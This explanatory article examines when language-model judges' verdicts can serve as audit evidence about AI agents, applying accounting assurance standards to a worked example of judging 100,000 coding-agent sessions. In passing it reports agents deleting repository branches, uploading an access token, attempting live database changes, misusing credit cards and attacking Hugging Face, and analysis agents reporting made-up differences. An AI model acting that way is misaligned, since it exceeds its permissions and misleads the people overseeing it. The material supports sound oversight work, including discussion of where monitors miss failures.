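# When model-generated judgments can count as audit evidence about AI systems

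## What are model-generated judgments, and why do AI audits use them?

A model-generated judgment is a verdict on an AI system's behaviour given by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. For example, a language model may judge that an answer was harmful or that a coding assistant deleted files without permission. Developers rely on these verdicts to compare models and filter training data. Outside auditors, who examine developers' claims about safety, have also begun to use them because AI systems produce far more text than people can read. The system being examined is the *target*, and a language model that scores or classifies its behaviour against written criteria is a *model judge*.

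Model judges make mistakes, and an auditor who relies on one may never look at most of the cases it scored. How much that matters depends on what the audit must deliver.

### What an audit is

In an audit, someone independent of the organisation that made a claim compares the claim with evidence, using written criteria, and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from two narrower activities, evaluation and verification. It defines *evaluation* as measuring or characterising a system, for example by counting how often it refuses dangerous requests, and *verification* as confirming whether one specific claim is true. The paper proposes that third parties with secure access to non-public information audit the most capable AI systems, using both evaluation and verification.

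Accountants have long worked this way. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence (enough evidence, of good enough quality), and a written report. In an audit of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools and acts over many steps with little supervision, the three parties would be the company that runs the agent, the auditor, and the customers or regulators who read the report. The company may also be a reader, but not the only one. The subject matter is what the agent did.

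The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, so an auditor could not assess the claim that an agent "behaves responsibly". A usable claim would be that at most 1.5% of the agent's sessions contain an unauthorised action, provided someone has written down which actions count as unauthorised. The company may count these sessions and ask the auditor to check the result, or the auditor may count them directly. In both cases, the auditor alone is responsible for the conclusion, even if an outside expert did part of the work.

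People who write about AI use "audit" to mean an independent examination of safety claims. The word has a narrower meaning in accounting, where the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) reserves it for work that gives the higher of two levels of confidence in historical financial information.

A developer testing its own system may run the same tests as an outside auditor, use the same model judge and write an equally careful report, but it isn't independent. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why that matters. First, developers compete on capability and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Second, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

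An outside review can find weaknesses in a company's own risk assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, but METR found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Outside assessments also have gaps. For example, the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw silently partway through.

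### Scores, panels and self-assessments

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the basic operation of a model judge as

ŷ = J(x, C)

The judge J takes an output x and criteria C, and returns a verdict ŷ. The verdict can be a yes or no, a score, a preference between two outputs or a written critique. In an audit of an agent, x would usually be a *transcript*, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one session. C would be the written rule for what counts as unauthorised. The hat on the y is statistical notation for an estimate, used here because the judge can be wrong about whether the session contains an unauthorised action.

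An auditor may also collect several verdicts on the same transcript and combine them, often by vote. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The software can run one model repeatedly over the same material or ask a panel of different models for separate judgments. Repeated runs measure how stable one model's answers are, and a panel measures how far different models agree. The paper is clear that neither establishes whether the answers are right. That requires comparing them with the truth, which in practice usually means an expert's validated judgment.

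A *self-assessment* is a model's statement about itself. For example, an agent might state at the end of a session that it stayed within its permissions, or a model might tell a tester that it would never delete a customer's data. An auditor can check the first statement against the session's transcript, but has much less to check the second against, because there is no transcript of situations the model has not yet faced.

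Judge scores, panel verdicts and self-assessments need separate treatment, even though all three are text from a language model and a report can easily present them in the same tone. A judge's score concerns recorded behaviour, a panel's verdict also shows how far its members agree, and a self-assessment comes from the system whose conduct is in question.

### Why auditors turn to model judges

AI audits use model-generated judgments mainly because of the volume of material to review. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and published logs totalling 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With the help of language models, they found previously unreported behaviour in those logs that a benchmark score alone would not have revealed, including agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking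 tasks.

Single runs have also become long. Pilditch and colleagues examined one in which an agent worked on a machine-learning research project. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated tasks. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all, and much of the text would be code and tool output, which take longer to read. Companies' internal use is larger still. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 of those sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to staff for review.

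Ordinary software can search logs of any length, but only for things that somebody can specify exactly. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wanted to find agents that had refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises. They first searched the transcripts for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but models phrase refusals in different ways, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. So they gave the transcripts to a language model with a four-category rubric. Unauthorised actions are even harder to search for, because the command that deletes a folder is identical whether the user asked for it or forbade it. Telling the two cases apart requires following the whole session.

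METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, done under time pressure by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", which produced well over a thousand pages.

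Some of that analysis was wrong. One of the analysis agents missed a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and it expects there are others it has not caught. But it also states that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI assistance.

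Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants access to people rather than more documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Interviews can explain how a company built a system and who signed off on it, but they are a poor way to find out how often an agent oversteps its permissions, since the staff may not have read the transcripts either.

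### One claim and 100,000 sessions

Suppose a company states that at most 1.5% of its coding agent's 100,000 sessions last quarter contained an unauthorised action. Anthropic keeps an internal log of real cases of such actions. In one, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent attempted changes to a live database.

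An auditor has to decide whether the company's claim holds. At ten minutes a session, reading everything would take one person more than eight working years, so the auditor gives the transcripts to a model judge. Suppose further that the true figure is 1%, or 1,000 sessions, which makes the company's claim true. The auditor does not know this. The judge catches 80% of the bad sessions and correctly clears 99% of the good ones, with these results:

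| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Session contains an unauthorised action | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Session contains none | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Three quantities describe the table.

- *Prevalence* is the true share of cases that contain the failure: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that the judge flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
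- *Specificity* is the share of failure-free cases that the judge clears: 98,010 out of 99,000, or 99%.

The company's claim is about prevalence, which is a property of the target. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well the judge performs on these sessions.

The judge flags 1,790 sessions, or 1.79%. An auditor who took that count at face value would conclude that the company had broken its 1.5% ceiling, and would be wrong. More than half of the flags are false alarms. This happens even though the judge errs on only one good session in a hundred, because good sessions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. A small error rate on a very large group produces more flags than a high success rate on a small one. In general,

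share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

which here gives 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0179. The second term hardly depends on the agent's conduct when failures are rare. If the agent had never taken an unauthorised action, this judge would still flag 1,000 sessions. Any true rate above about 0.63% would push the raw count past 1,500, so a company could be at less than half its stated ceiling and still appear to exceed it.

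Anthropic has built a model-based classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out. By Anthropic's own figures, which gu-log (2026) reproduces, the full system wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Its sensitivity was therefore 83%, from a small sample, and its specificity 99.6%. These rates are slightly higher than the 80% and 99% assumed earlier, but they apply to single calls, and a session contains many. If false alarms occurred independently at 0.4% per call, nearly 8% of clean twenty-call sessions would contain at least one, so 99% specificity is a fairly demanding assumption for whole sessions.

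The 80% may also be too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked a deployed food-ordering agent. Human reviewers also read all the transcripts. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine problem patterns the reviewers found, or 22%. In another batch, of 100 rounds, it flagged no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The 22% is a share of patterns rather than sessions, so it isn't strictly a sensitivity as the table uses the term, but it is far below 80%.

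A judge that weak could mislead the auditor in the company's favour. Suppose it caught only 22% of bad sessions and cleared 99% of good ones, and the true rate of bad sessions was 2%. Out of 100,000 sessions, it would flag 440 bad ones and 980 good ones, a total of 1,420. The flagged rate would be 1.42%, which is under the 1.5% ceiling even though the company's claim was false.

In the main example, the auditor sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows 1,790 flags and 98,210 clearances. The auditor doesn't know how many of each are correct, or the true rate of bad sessions. The judge missed 200 bad sessions, which are about one in every 491 of those it cleared. What would the auditor have to know about the judge, and how much would people have to check, before the flags could support a conclusion about the company's claim?

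## What makes information count as audit evidence?

Financial auditors also rely on records that they cannot check one by one, and their profession has written rules on when they may. The main rules are in International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), *Audit Evidence*. The IAASB wrote it for company accounts, but its test for evidence is general enough to apply to a model judge.

### Quantity and quality

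The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, publishes its own edition of the standard, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, which requires auditors to obtain *sufficient appropriate* audit evidence. *Sufficiency* measures the quantity of evidence and *appropriateness* measures its quality. Appropriateness has two parts. *Relevance* is the logical connection between the information and the purpose of the test. *Reliability* is how far the auditor can trust the information, given its source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it.

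More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Suppose the auditor in the running example gave the judge a random 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions, and the judge flagged about 18 of them. Given sampling error, the flagged rate across all sessions could be anywhere from about 1.0% to 2.6%, so the auditor could neither accept nor reject the company's claimed ceiling of 1.5%. With 10,000 sessions, the range would narrow to roughly 1.53% to 2.05%, and the auditor would reject the claim with some confidence, even though it is true. The larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the share of sessions that the judge flags, which includes false alarms.

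Relevance depends on which kind of error the auditor is looking for. In the FRC's example, an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can examine the debts on its books. To find debts the company has left out, the auditor needs other material, such as unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements.

The same holds for the judge's flags. If people read all 1,790 flagged sessions, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each, they would confirm 800 and throw out 990 false alarms. They would still know nothing about the 98,210 sessions that the judge cleared, and the company's claim would be false if more than 700 of those (about 0.71%) were bad. Because the claim sets a ceiling on bad sessions, the most important evidence is in the cleared sessions.

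The FRC lists several rules of thumb for reliability, all with exceptions. Information from independent outside sources is usually more reliable than information from the company. Original documents are better than copies, and written records are better than oral accounts. By these rules, a server log written during the session is better evidence than a copy that the company's staff later reformatted. But an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge of the subject, so an auditor can't trust a model judge merely because an unconnected company built it.

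Evidence may also conflict. If the company counts fewer than 1.5% of sessions as bad and the judge counts 1.79%, ISA 500 requires the auditor to work out what further procedures would resolve the inconsistency.

### Risk and levels of assurance

The amount of evidence an auditor needs rises with the risk that the claim is wrong and falls as the quality of the evidence improves. Under the standard, the auditor aims to reduce *audit risk* to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated (wrong by enough to matter to their readers).

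Under this definition, the weaker judge described earlier creates audit risk because it made a false claim look true. Rejecting the company's true claim because of the judge's false alarms would be unfair to the company, but it isn't audit risk.

Auditing textbooks often write the relationship as a product:

audit risk = risk that the claim is materially wrong × risk that the auditor's tests miss it

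Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the agent can only read files, the auditor might put the chance that the claim is false at 10% before testing. Tests that miss a false claim half the time would then be good enough. If the agent can change live databases and has a history of overstepping, the auditor might start at 50%, and the tests could miss a false claim at most one time in ten. ISA 500 sets no figures and leaves the acceptable level to professional judgment.

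An audit of an agent's conduct would fall under another IAASB standard, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes the standard's two levels of confidence. *Reasonable assurance*, the higher level, leads to a positive opinion, for example that no more than 1.5% of sessions contained an unauthorised action. *Limited assurance* involves less work and leads to a negative statement, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest the company's figure is materially wrong.

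A limited assurance conclusion says that nothing came to the auditor's attention to indicate a material problem. This wording is risky with a model judge. If the judge misses most bad sessions, the auditor will see few of them and could make the statement honestly while telling the reader very little. Even for limited assurance, the auditor needs some evidence that the judge would have found a problem if there were one.

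### The revision of August 2026

The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500 on 5 August 2026. Its consultation page, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026), gives 15 December as the deadline for comments. Under its work plan, the IAASB aims to finalise the standard in the fourth quarter of 2027. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) summarises the draft by paragraph in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The AUASB expects the new rules to apply to financial periods that begin about 18 months after approval, or around the middle of 2029. The current ISA 500 stays in force until then.

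Audit evidence is currently defined as information that the auditor uses in reaching a conclusion. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. An AUASB agenda paper from March 2026 describes this as an input-output model, with information as the input and audit evidence as the output. The judge's 1,790 flags are therefore an input until the auditor tests whether they are relevant and reliable, however many sessions the judge reads.

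The auditor would also have to *evaluate* relevance and reliability, while the current standard only requires *considering* them. An auditor might claim to have considered a judge's reliability after noting that many companies use it. Evaluating its reliability means deciding, with reasons, whether the judge's verdicts are good enough for this test.

The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The AUASB stresses that the auditor decides which of these are significant in the circumstances, rather than treating them as a checklist. For information the company produced, the draft still specifically requires the auditor to evaluate accuracy and completeness as far as necessary. To establish reliability, the auditor must test the company's controls over the information (its safeguards against error) or perform other procedures.

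An AUASB paper from June 2026 adds that auditors need not document how they considered each attribute. This is reasonable for invoices, since auditors broadly agree on what can go wrong with them. Auditors have much less shared experience with model judges, and readers can't tell whether an auditor was right to set some attributes aside if they can't see which ones. It would be better for auditors of AI systems to record how they considered all five.

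Two related proposals would stop auditors from using evidence selectively. The first would bar them from designing procedures to favour supporting evidence or leave out contradictory evidence. The second would require them to consider all the evidence they obtained, including any that contradicts the claim, before giving an opinion. An auditor who ran the judge with four sets of instructions therefore couldn't report only the run with a result below 1.5%.

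The draft has no technology-specific requirements, only guidance in an appendix. A version of that guidance in the AUASB's March paper lists reasons for an auditor to look harder at a tool's results, including large volumes of information, unstructured or subjective material such as text, and outputs that are difficult to trace to the inputs, reproduce or verify. Most of these apply to a language model that reads transcripts. The guidance also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output, which may be stronger when people can't see how the tool reached its result. The IAASB has since published the first of four guides on how audit firms should manage AI tools, as the Singapore accountancy body ISCA reports in *International News* (2026).

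New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) expects the changes to add work to some audits. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), it says small firms may face proportionately higher costs because they have fewer specialists.

### The US standard

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its evidence standard, AS 1105, also requires sufficient appropriate evidence. The PCAOB amended it in 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine large amounts of electronic information. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* emphasises that the auditor's basic duty is the same with or without such software.

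The US amendments are narrower than the IAASB's draft but further along. New paragraph .10A covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to its auditor. As quoted by the PCAOB (2025), it requires the auditor to evaluate whether that information is reliable, starting with an understanding of where the company got it. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). By analogy, if the company in the running example hired another firm to score its sessions and gave the scores to the auditor, the auditor would have to find out how that firm produced them.

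Under another amendment, an auditor who uses one procedure for more than one purpose must achieve each purpose, according to the summary in the Federal Register (2024). For instance, an auditor could read the flagged sessions both to confirm incidents and to measure the judge's performance. This would confirm incidents but only partly measure performance, because the flagged sessions don't include those the judge missed.

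The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* also tie relevance to the information's level of detail. Suppose four-fifths of the bad sessions are short, and the judge catches 95% of those but only 20% of the long ones. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, as in the running example. An auditor who relied on that average would greatly overestimate how many of the long bad sessions the judge catches.

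### Five attributes of a judge's verdicts

In the running example, the judge's verdict is accurate in 98,810 of 100,000 sessions, or 98.8%. A judge that cleared every session would do slightly better, at 99%, but would find none of the failures. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless when failures are rare, and the auditor has to establish sensitivity and specificity separately. To do this, the auditor has people label sessions from both the flagged and the cleared groups without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts. The number of sessions they need to label depends on how rare the failures are.

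*Completeness* depends more on the transcripts than on the judge. Some sessions may never have reached the log, perhaps because the agent crashed. Suppose there were 2,000 such sessions on top of the 100,000, and 30% of them contained an unauthorised action. The true rate would then be 1,600 out of 102,000, or 1.57%. The company's claim would be false, and the auditor could not tell from the judge's output. The auditor could look for missing sessions by matching the transcripts against records the company keeps for another purpose, such as bills for computing time.

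Parts of a session can also go missing. Pilditch and colleagues examined a long run in which a judge that received only the main agent's transcript would have seen about a ninth of what happened. The auditor should check how much of each transcript the judge received, and count the sessions for which it returned an error or no verdict.

A transcript is *authentic* if it is the original record and nobody has altered it. The auditor could take a sample of logs directly from the server and compare them with the company's copies. The auditor could also check records from other systems. For example, if an agent deleted a branch of a code repository, the hosting service's activity log may show the deletion even if the transcript doesn't. The auditor also needs to check that the verdicts came from the stated version of the judge with the stated instructions, and can do this by rerunning a sample.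 The AUASB notes that the draft does not require auditors to consider the authenticity of every record.

*Absence of bias* is harder to establish, because a judge's errors can push its count either way. The gap between the judge's count and the truth is

share flagged − prevalence = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) − prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

In the running example, the gap is 0.0099 − 0.0020, so the judge overstates the rate by 0.79 percentage points. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the gap shrinks to zero when about 4.8% of sessions are bad, and above that the judge understates the rate. The direction of the error depends partly on how the agent behaves, so a test on one agent doesn't show whether the judge will overstate or understate the rate for another.

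Bias can also come from people with a stake in the answer. If the company wrote the judge's instructions and revised them after seeing the counts, it may have unintentionally settled on a lenient version. The auditor should obtain every version of the instructions and the results from each, or write the instructions independently and finalize them before running the judge on any sessions.

The remaining attribute, *credibility*, concerns the source of the information. For outside sources, the FRC suggests looking at competence, reputation, the auditor's past experience with the source and the company's ability to influence the information. For a model judge, the useful track record is its performance on similar transcripts under similar rules, even if its developer has an excellent reputation. High scores on a test of harmful chatbot answers are weak support for the judge's verdicts on coding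 sessions.

An auditor may be able to avoid some of this work by testing the company's controls. The company might, for example, keep the judge's version fixed, log every change to its instructions, and regularly mix in sessions whose correct verdict is already known. The auditor would have to check that these controls worked throughout the quarter. If the company replaced the judge in the second month, a test in the third month provides little evidence about the first. Only the sessions with known verdicts help show whether the judge's verdicts are right, since the other two controls show only that the company ran the same judge in the same way.

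The IAASB's proposals would let an auditor respond to a risk by testing controls alone only in narrow circumstances. According to the AUASB, the underlying risk must not be at the higher end of the scale, and the controls must reduce it to an acceptably low level. The risk from an agent that can delete a live database would probably not meet the first condition.

### From accounts to agents

ISA 500 and AS 1105 apply to audits of financial statements, so an auditor examining an AI agent can borrow their tests but isn't bound by them. The formal link between financial audits and AI audits is ISAE 3000, which also requires sufficient appropriate evidence and uses the five-part structure set out earlier. Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, argues that the field should adopt this structure and work on what it lacks, above all criteria for judging how AI systems behave.

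The EU's Digital Services Act set a large-scale precedent by requiring independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Brown's firm had lobbied for this approach and considers it a success. But Brown reports that auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, and struggled to assess what the algorithms did. Few criteria existed for that assessment, so each audit firm developed its own.

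ISAE 3000 permits criteria written for a single audit, but the auditor must then do more work to show that they are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In the running example, the main criterion is the written rule for what counts as unauthorised. If the rule doesn't settle whether an agent may delete temporary files that it created itself, human reviewers will disagree about sessions where this happens, and comparing the judge's verdicts with their labels will be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

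Accounts also stay the same when someone checks them again, while an AI agent may handle the same task differently on a second attempt. Brown notes that the profession has no settled answer on how many outputs make a sufficient sample. The company's claim avoids part of this difficulty because it covers last quarter's sessions, which are finished and recorded. A claim about next quarter would be much harder to support, since the company might update the agent and customers might give it different work.

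Materiality also needs rethinking. Accountants can usually express it as a sum of money, but under the 1.5% ceiling, an agent that opened a file without permission counts the same as one that wiped a customer's database. Before the judge runs, the auditor would have to decide which actions are serious enough to affect the conclusion on their own, even if the overall rate stays below the ceiling.

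## Is a model judge a tool, an expert or the company's own word?

How an auditor must treat information also depends on who produced it. Financial auditors may run software themselves, hire a specialist, take figures from the company's systems or accept a signed statement from its managers, and each has its own rules. The auditing standards have no separate category for a language model's verdicts, so an auditor must decide which existing category fits. These rules were written for financial audits, but ISAE 3000 has similar ones on experts and signed statements.

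Suppose the judge in the running example clears a session in which the agent deleted a branch of a code repository. The verdict reads the same no matter who ran the judge. But the auditor may know a lot or very little about how the verdict was produced, and the person who wrote the judge's instructions may have wanted a particular answer.

### A tool that the auditor runs

In the simplest case, the auditor picks the model, writes its instructions and runs it on transcripts taken directly from the server. The judge is then an *automated tool or technique*, the profession's term for software used in audit procedures. In June 2025 guidance, the FRC described a research tool built on a language model as "arguably" in this category.

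The auditor must check that such a tool is fit for the job. According to the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), regulators who inspect audits find that auditors don't consistently check whether the input data are relevant and reliable, whether the procedure works as designed, and whether the output serves its purpose. A judge could pass the first two checks and fail the last. For example, a judge designed to alert security staff would flag even doubtful sessions, because the staff would rather look at a false alarm than miss an attack. The number of flagged sessions would then be a poor estimate of how many are bad.

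It is less clear how much the auditor must understand about how the tool works. The IAASB has asked whether auditors always need to understand a tool's logic, or whether evaluating the usefulness of its output is sometimes enough. Only the second is realistic for a model judge. The judge can write an explanation of each verdict, which helps a reviewer find the relevant passage, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the judge reached its verdict.

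An auditor who runs the judge also has to address what it finds. Reading 1,790 flagged sessions takes about 300 hours, so the auditor might drop the judge and have people read a random sample of all sessions instead. The IAASB reports that some regulators object to this kind of switch in financial audits, because auditors cannot "unsee" a tool's results. At the least, the auditor would have to find out why the judge flagged so many sessions.

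### An expert with a measurable error rate

Auditors often need knowledge they lack, so they might hire a geologist to help value a mine or a security engineer to help interpret an agent's commands. *International Standard on Auditing 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*, reproduced on the website Masomo Msingi, contains the rules for such specialists. Under ISA 620, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence (the type and level of their expertise), capability (whether they can apply it on this job with the time and access they have) and objectivity (whether bias, a conflict of interest or outside pressure could affect their judgment).

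The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) describes a recent amendment to the standard, paragraph 9A, which bars the auditor from using the work of an expert who lacks the competence, capability or objectivity needed for the auditor's purposes. The standard previously only implied this.

A model judge does much of what the security engineer would do, since it reads a transcript and applies a rule to it. But the standards assume that experts are people, so a model isn't formally an auditor's expert. In May 2025, the IAASB listed this assumption as something to keep under review, at low priority because it had received little feedback about it.

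The three tests are still useful for a model judge. Its competence is its sensitivity and specificity on sessions like those in the audit. Its capability depends on whether it received the whole transcript and could process that much text at once. Its objectivity depends largely on who built it, who wrote its instructions and what they stood to gain.

An auditor may be able to assess a model judge's competence better than a human expert's. Auditors usually assess human experts by their qualifications, experience and reputation, which are indirect signs of how often they are right, but they can measure a model judge's errors directly. If the judge flags 80 of a random sample of 100 sessions that people have identified as bad, its sensitivity is probably between about 71% and 87%. The auditor can repeat the test whenever the model changes. An auditor could test a human expert this way too,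 but few experts would work through several hundred practice cases before each job.

A known error rate doesn't make the judge accountable, however. A professional body can discipline an engineer, and a client can sue one, so engineers have reason to admit when a question is outside their field. A model has no licence or livelihood to lose. Its mistakes may also spread further than one engineer's, because if many audit firms use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of incident. Someone else has to answer for the verdicts, which makes the judge more like a tool than an expert.

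Auditors could still adopt paragraph 9A as their own policy for judges. A judge that catches only 22% of bad sessions may be good enough to find incidents for people to read, since a confirmed incident is real however many others the judge missed. But it is not competent to clear sessions, and under the rule for experts the auditor would have to stop using it for that purpose rather than just disclose the weakness in the report.

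ISA 620 applies more directly when an accounting firm hires an AI-testing company to run the judge and report a figure, because the testing company is then the expert. The IAASB expects experts' work to become harder to evaluate when they use opaque technology, and it notes that regulators already find that auditors don't consistently check whether an expert's findings are relevant and reasonable. The accounting firm should therefore ask to see how the testing company compared the judge with human reviewers.

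### Information from the company

If the company ran the judge and gave the auditor the results, those results are information produced by the company, and the auditor must test their accuracy and completeness. *Addressing the Risk of Overreliance on Technology*, from the International Federation of Accountants, distinguishes this case from the auditor's own tools. So does a practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. The practice aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its reporting. In the running example, the auditor would ask at the outset whether the company used a judge to support its claim of at most 1.5%. If it did, that judge is part of what the auditor is examining.

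An auditor could rerun the company's judge on a sample of sessions. Matching verdicts would confirm that the company ran the judge as described, but a judge that missed a deletion the first time will probably miss it again.

The auditor also needs to know whether anyone changed the verdicts afterwards. Suppose the company's staff read some of the 1,790 flagged sessions and overturned 400 flags. The count falls to 1,390, or 1.39%, which is under the ceiling. Those corrections may all be right, since 990 of the flags are false alarms. But staff who review only flagged sessions can only lower the count. If they removed every false alarm, the company would report 0.8%. The true rate is 1%, because the judge cleared another 200 bad sessions that nobody reviewed.

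If the company paid an outside firm to run the judge, that firm is a *management's expert*. ISA 500 covers this case and, like ISA 620, requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capability and objectivity. How thorough the evaluation must be depends on how much the expert's work matters to the audit.

### A signed statement

Sometimes the auditor receives only a statement. International Standard on Auditing 580 (ISA 580), *Written Representations*, covers letters in which managers confirm certain matters, for example that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. Auditors must obtain such letters, but a letter alone is not sufficient evidence for anything it covers.

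If the company states in a letter that its internal review found unauthorised actions in 0.9% of sessions, but provides no transcripts, instructions or individual verdicts, the auditor has only the company's word, even though a language model produced the figure. The letter still has some value because it identifies people who vouch for the figure and may face consequences if they knowingly misled the auditor.

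An agent's self-assessment, such as a statement that it stayed within its permissions, doesn't even have the standing of a management representation unless someone at the company adopts it. Both come from the party under examination, but an agent isn't a manager and can't take responsibility for a claim, however accurate the claim is.

### How the same verdict changes category

The category depends mainly on who controlled the judge.

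| Who chose the model, wrote the instructions and ran it | Closest category | What the auditor must establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor | Auditor's tool | The inputs are sound, the judge works as designed and its output suits the purpose |
| A testing firm hired by the auditor | Auditor's expert (the firm) | The firm is competent, capable and objective, and its work is adequate |
| A testing firm hired by the company | Management's expert (the firm) | The same qualities, and whether the work is suitable as evidence for this claim |
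| The company | Information produced by the company | The results are accurate and complete |
| The company, which shares only a figure in a signed letter | Written representation | Other evidence supports the figure |

Some arrangements fall between these rows. An auditor might independently run the company's judge with the company's instructions. The auditor then chooses the transcripts and the model version, but the company has still decided how strict the judge is. If the instructions are lenient, the auditor could run everything correctly and still accept a false claim, as with the judge that caught only 22% of bad sessions. The auditor should therefore treat the instructions as information from the company and test them separately.

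An auditor may write the instructions and run the judge, but use a model developed by the same company as the agent. This is a little like weighing a warehouse's goods on the owner's scales. An auditor can do that after checking the scales with known weights, and can check the judge in a similar way, using sessions for which people have already established the verdicts. But scales tend to be wrong by a similar amount for similar loads, while a judge may be accurate on most sessions and fail on one particular kind. A judge and an agent from the same developer may also share blind spots.

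The auditor also depends on the developer for information. The IAASB notes that outside suppliers of audit tools typically limit what they disclose, to protect their intellectual property. Here the supplier is the developer, which also has a stake in the result. If the developer hosts the model, it could change the model between the auditor's test and the main run, perhaps in a routine update.

Under ISA 620, auditors can apply safeguards when something threatens an expert's objectivity, and the same approach would work for a model judge. The auditor could keep the test sessions secret from the developer, fix the model version, repeat the test after the main run and give a sample to a judge from another developer. If the developer won't allow the first three, the auditor should use a different model.

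### The UK regulator's guidance

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives more detail on tools that auditors run themselves. It appeared on 30 March and is meant for audit firms' central teams that develop AI tools for financial audits. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the accountancy body for England and Wales, calls it a world first for an audit regulator.

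The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three categories. A *deficient output* is wrong or incomplete, as when the judge overlooks a deletion in a long transcript. *Misuse of output* happens when someone misreads an appropriate output, for instance by treating all 1,790 flags as confirmed incidents. A *non-compliant methodology* fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works well and staff follow the rules. An audit firm would run this risk if its manual let staff accept the 98,210 clearances with no further evidence.

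It describes four kinds of mitigation for deficient outputs: designing the system well, certifying it before use, training staff and setting rules for them, and having people review its output or oversee its operation. The firm chooses the mix. A tool that does well in testing may need less review afterwards, but central testing provides less assurance if each audit team writes its own instructions.

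Certification covers a tool in a particular use, so a judge certified on customer-service chats would need new testing before it scored coding sessions. The FRC suggests testing typical cases, edge cases, diverse cases and known weaknesses, and testing again after a significant update. Its practical answer to the question the IAASB had left open is that a firm may use a model even if it can't inspect the training data or internal logic, though it may have to test the outputs more.

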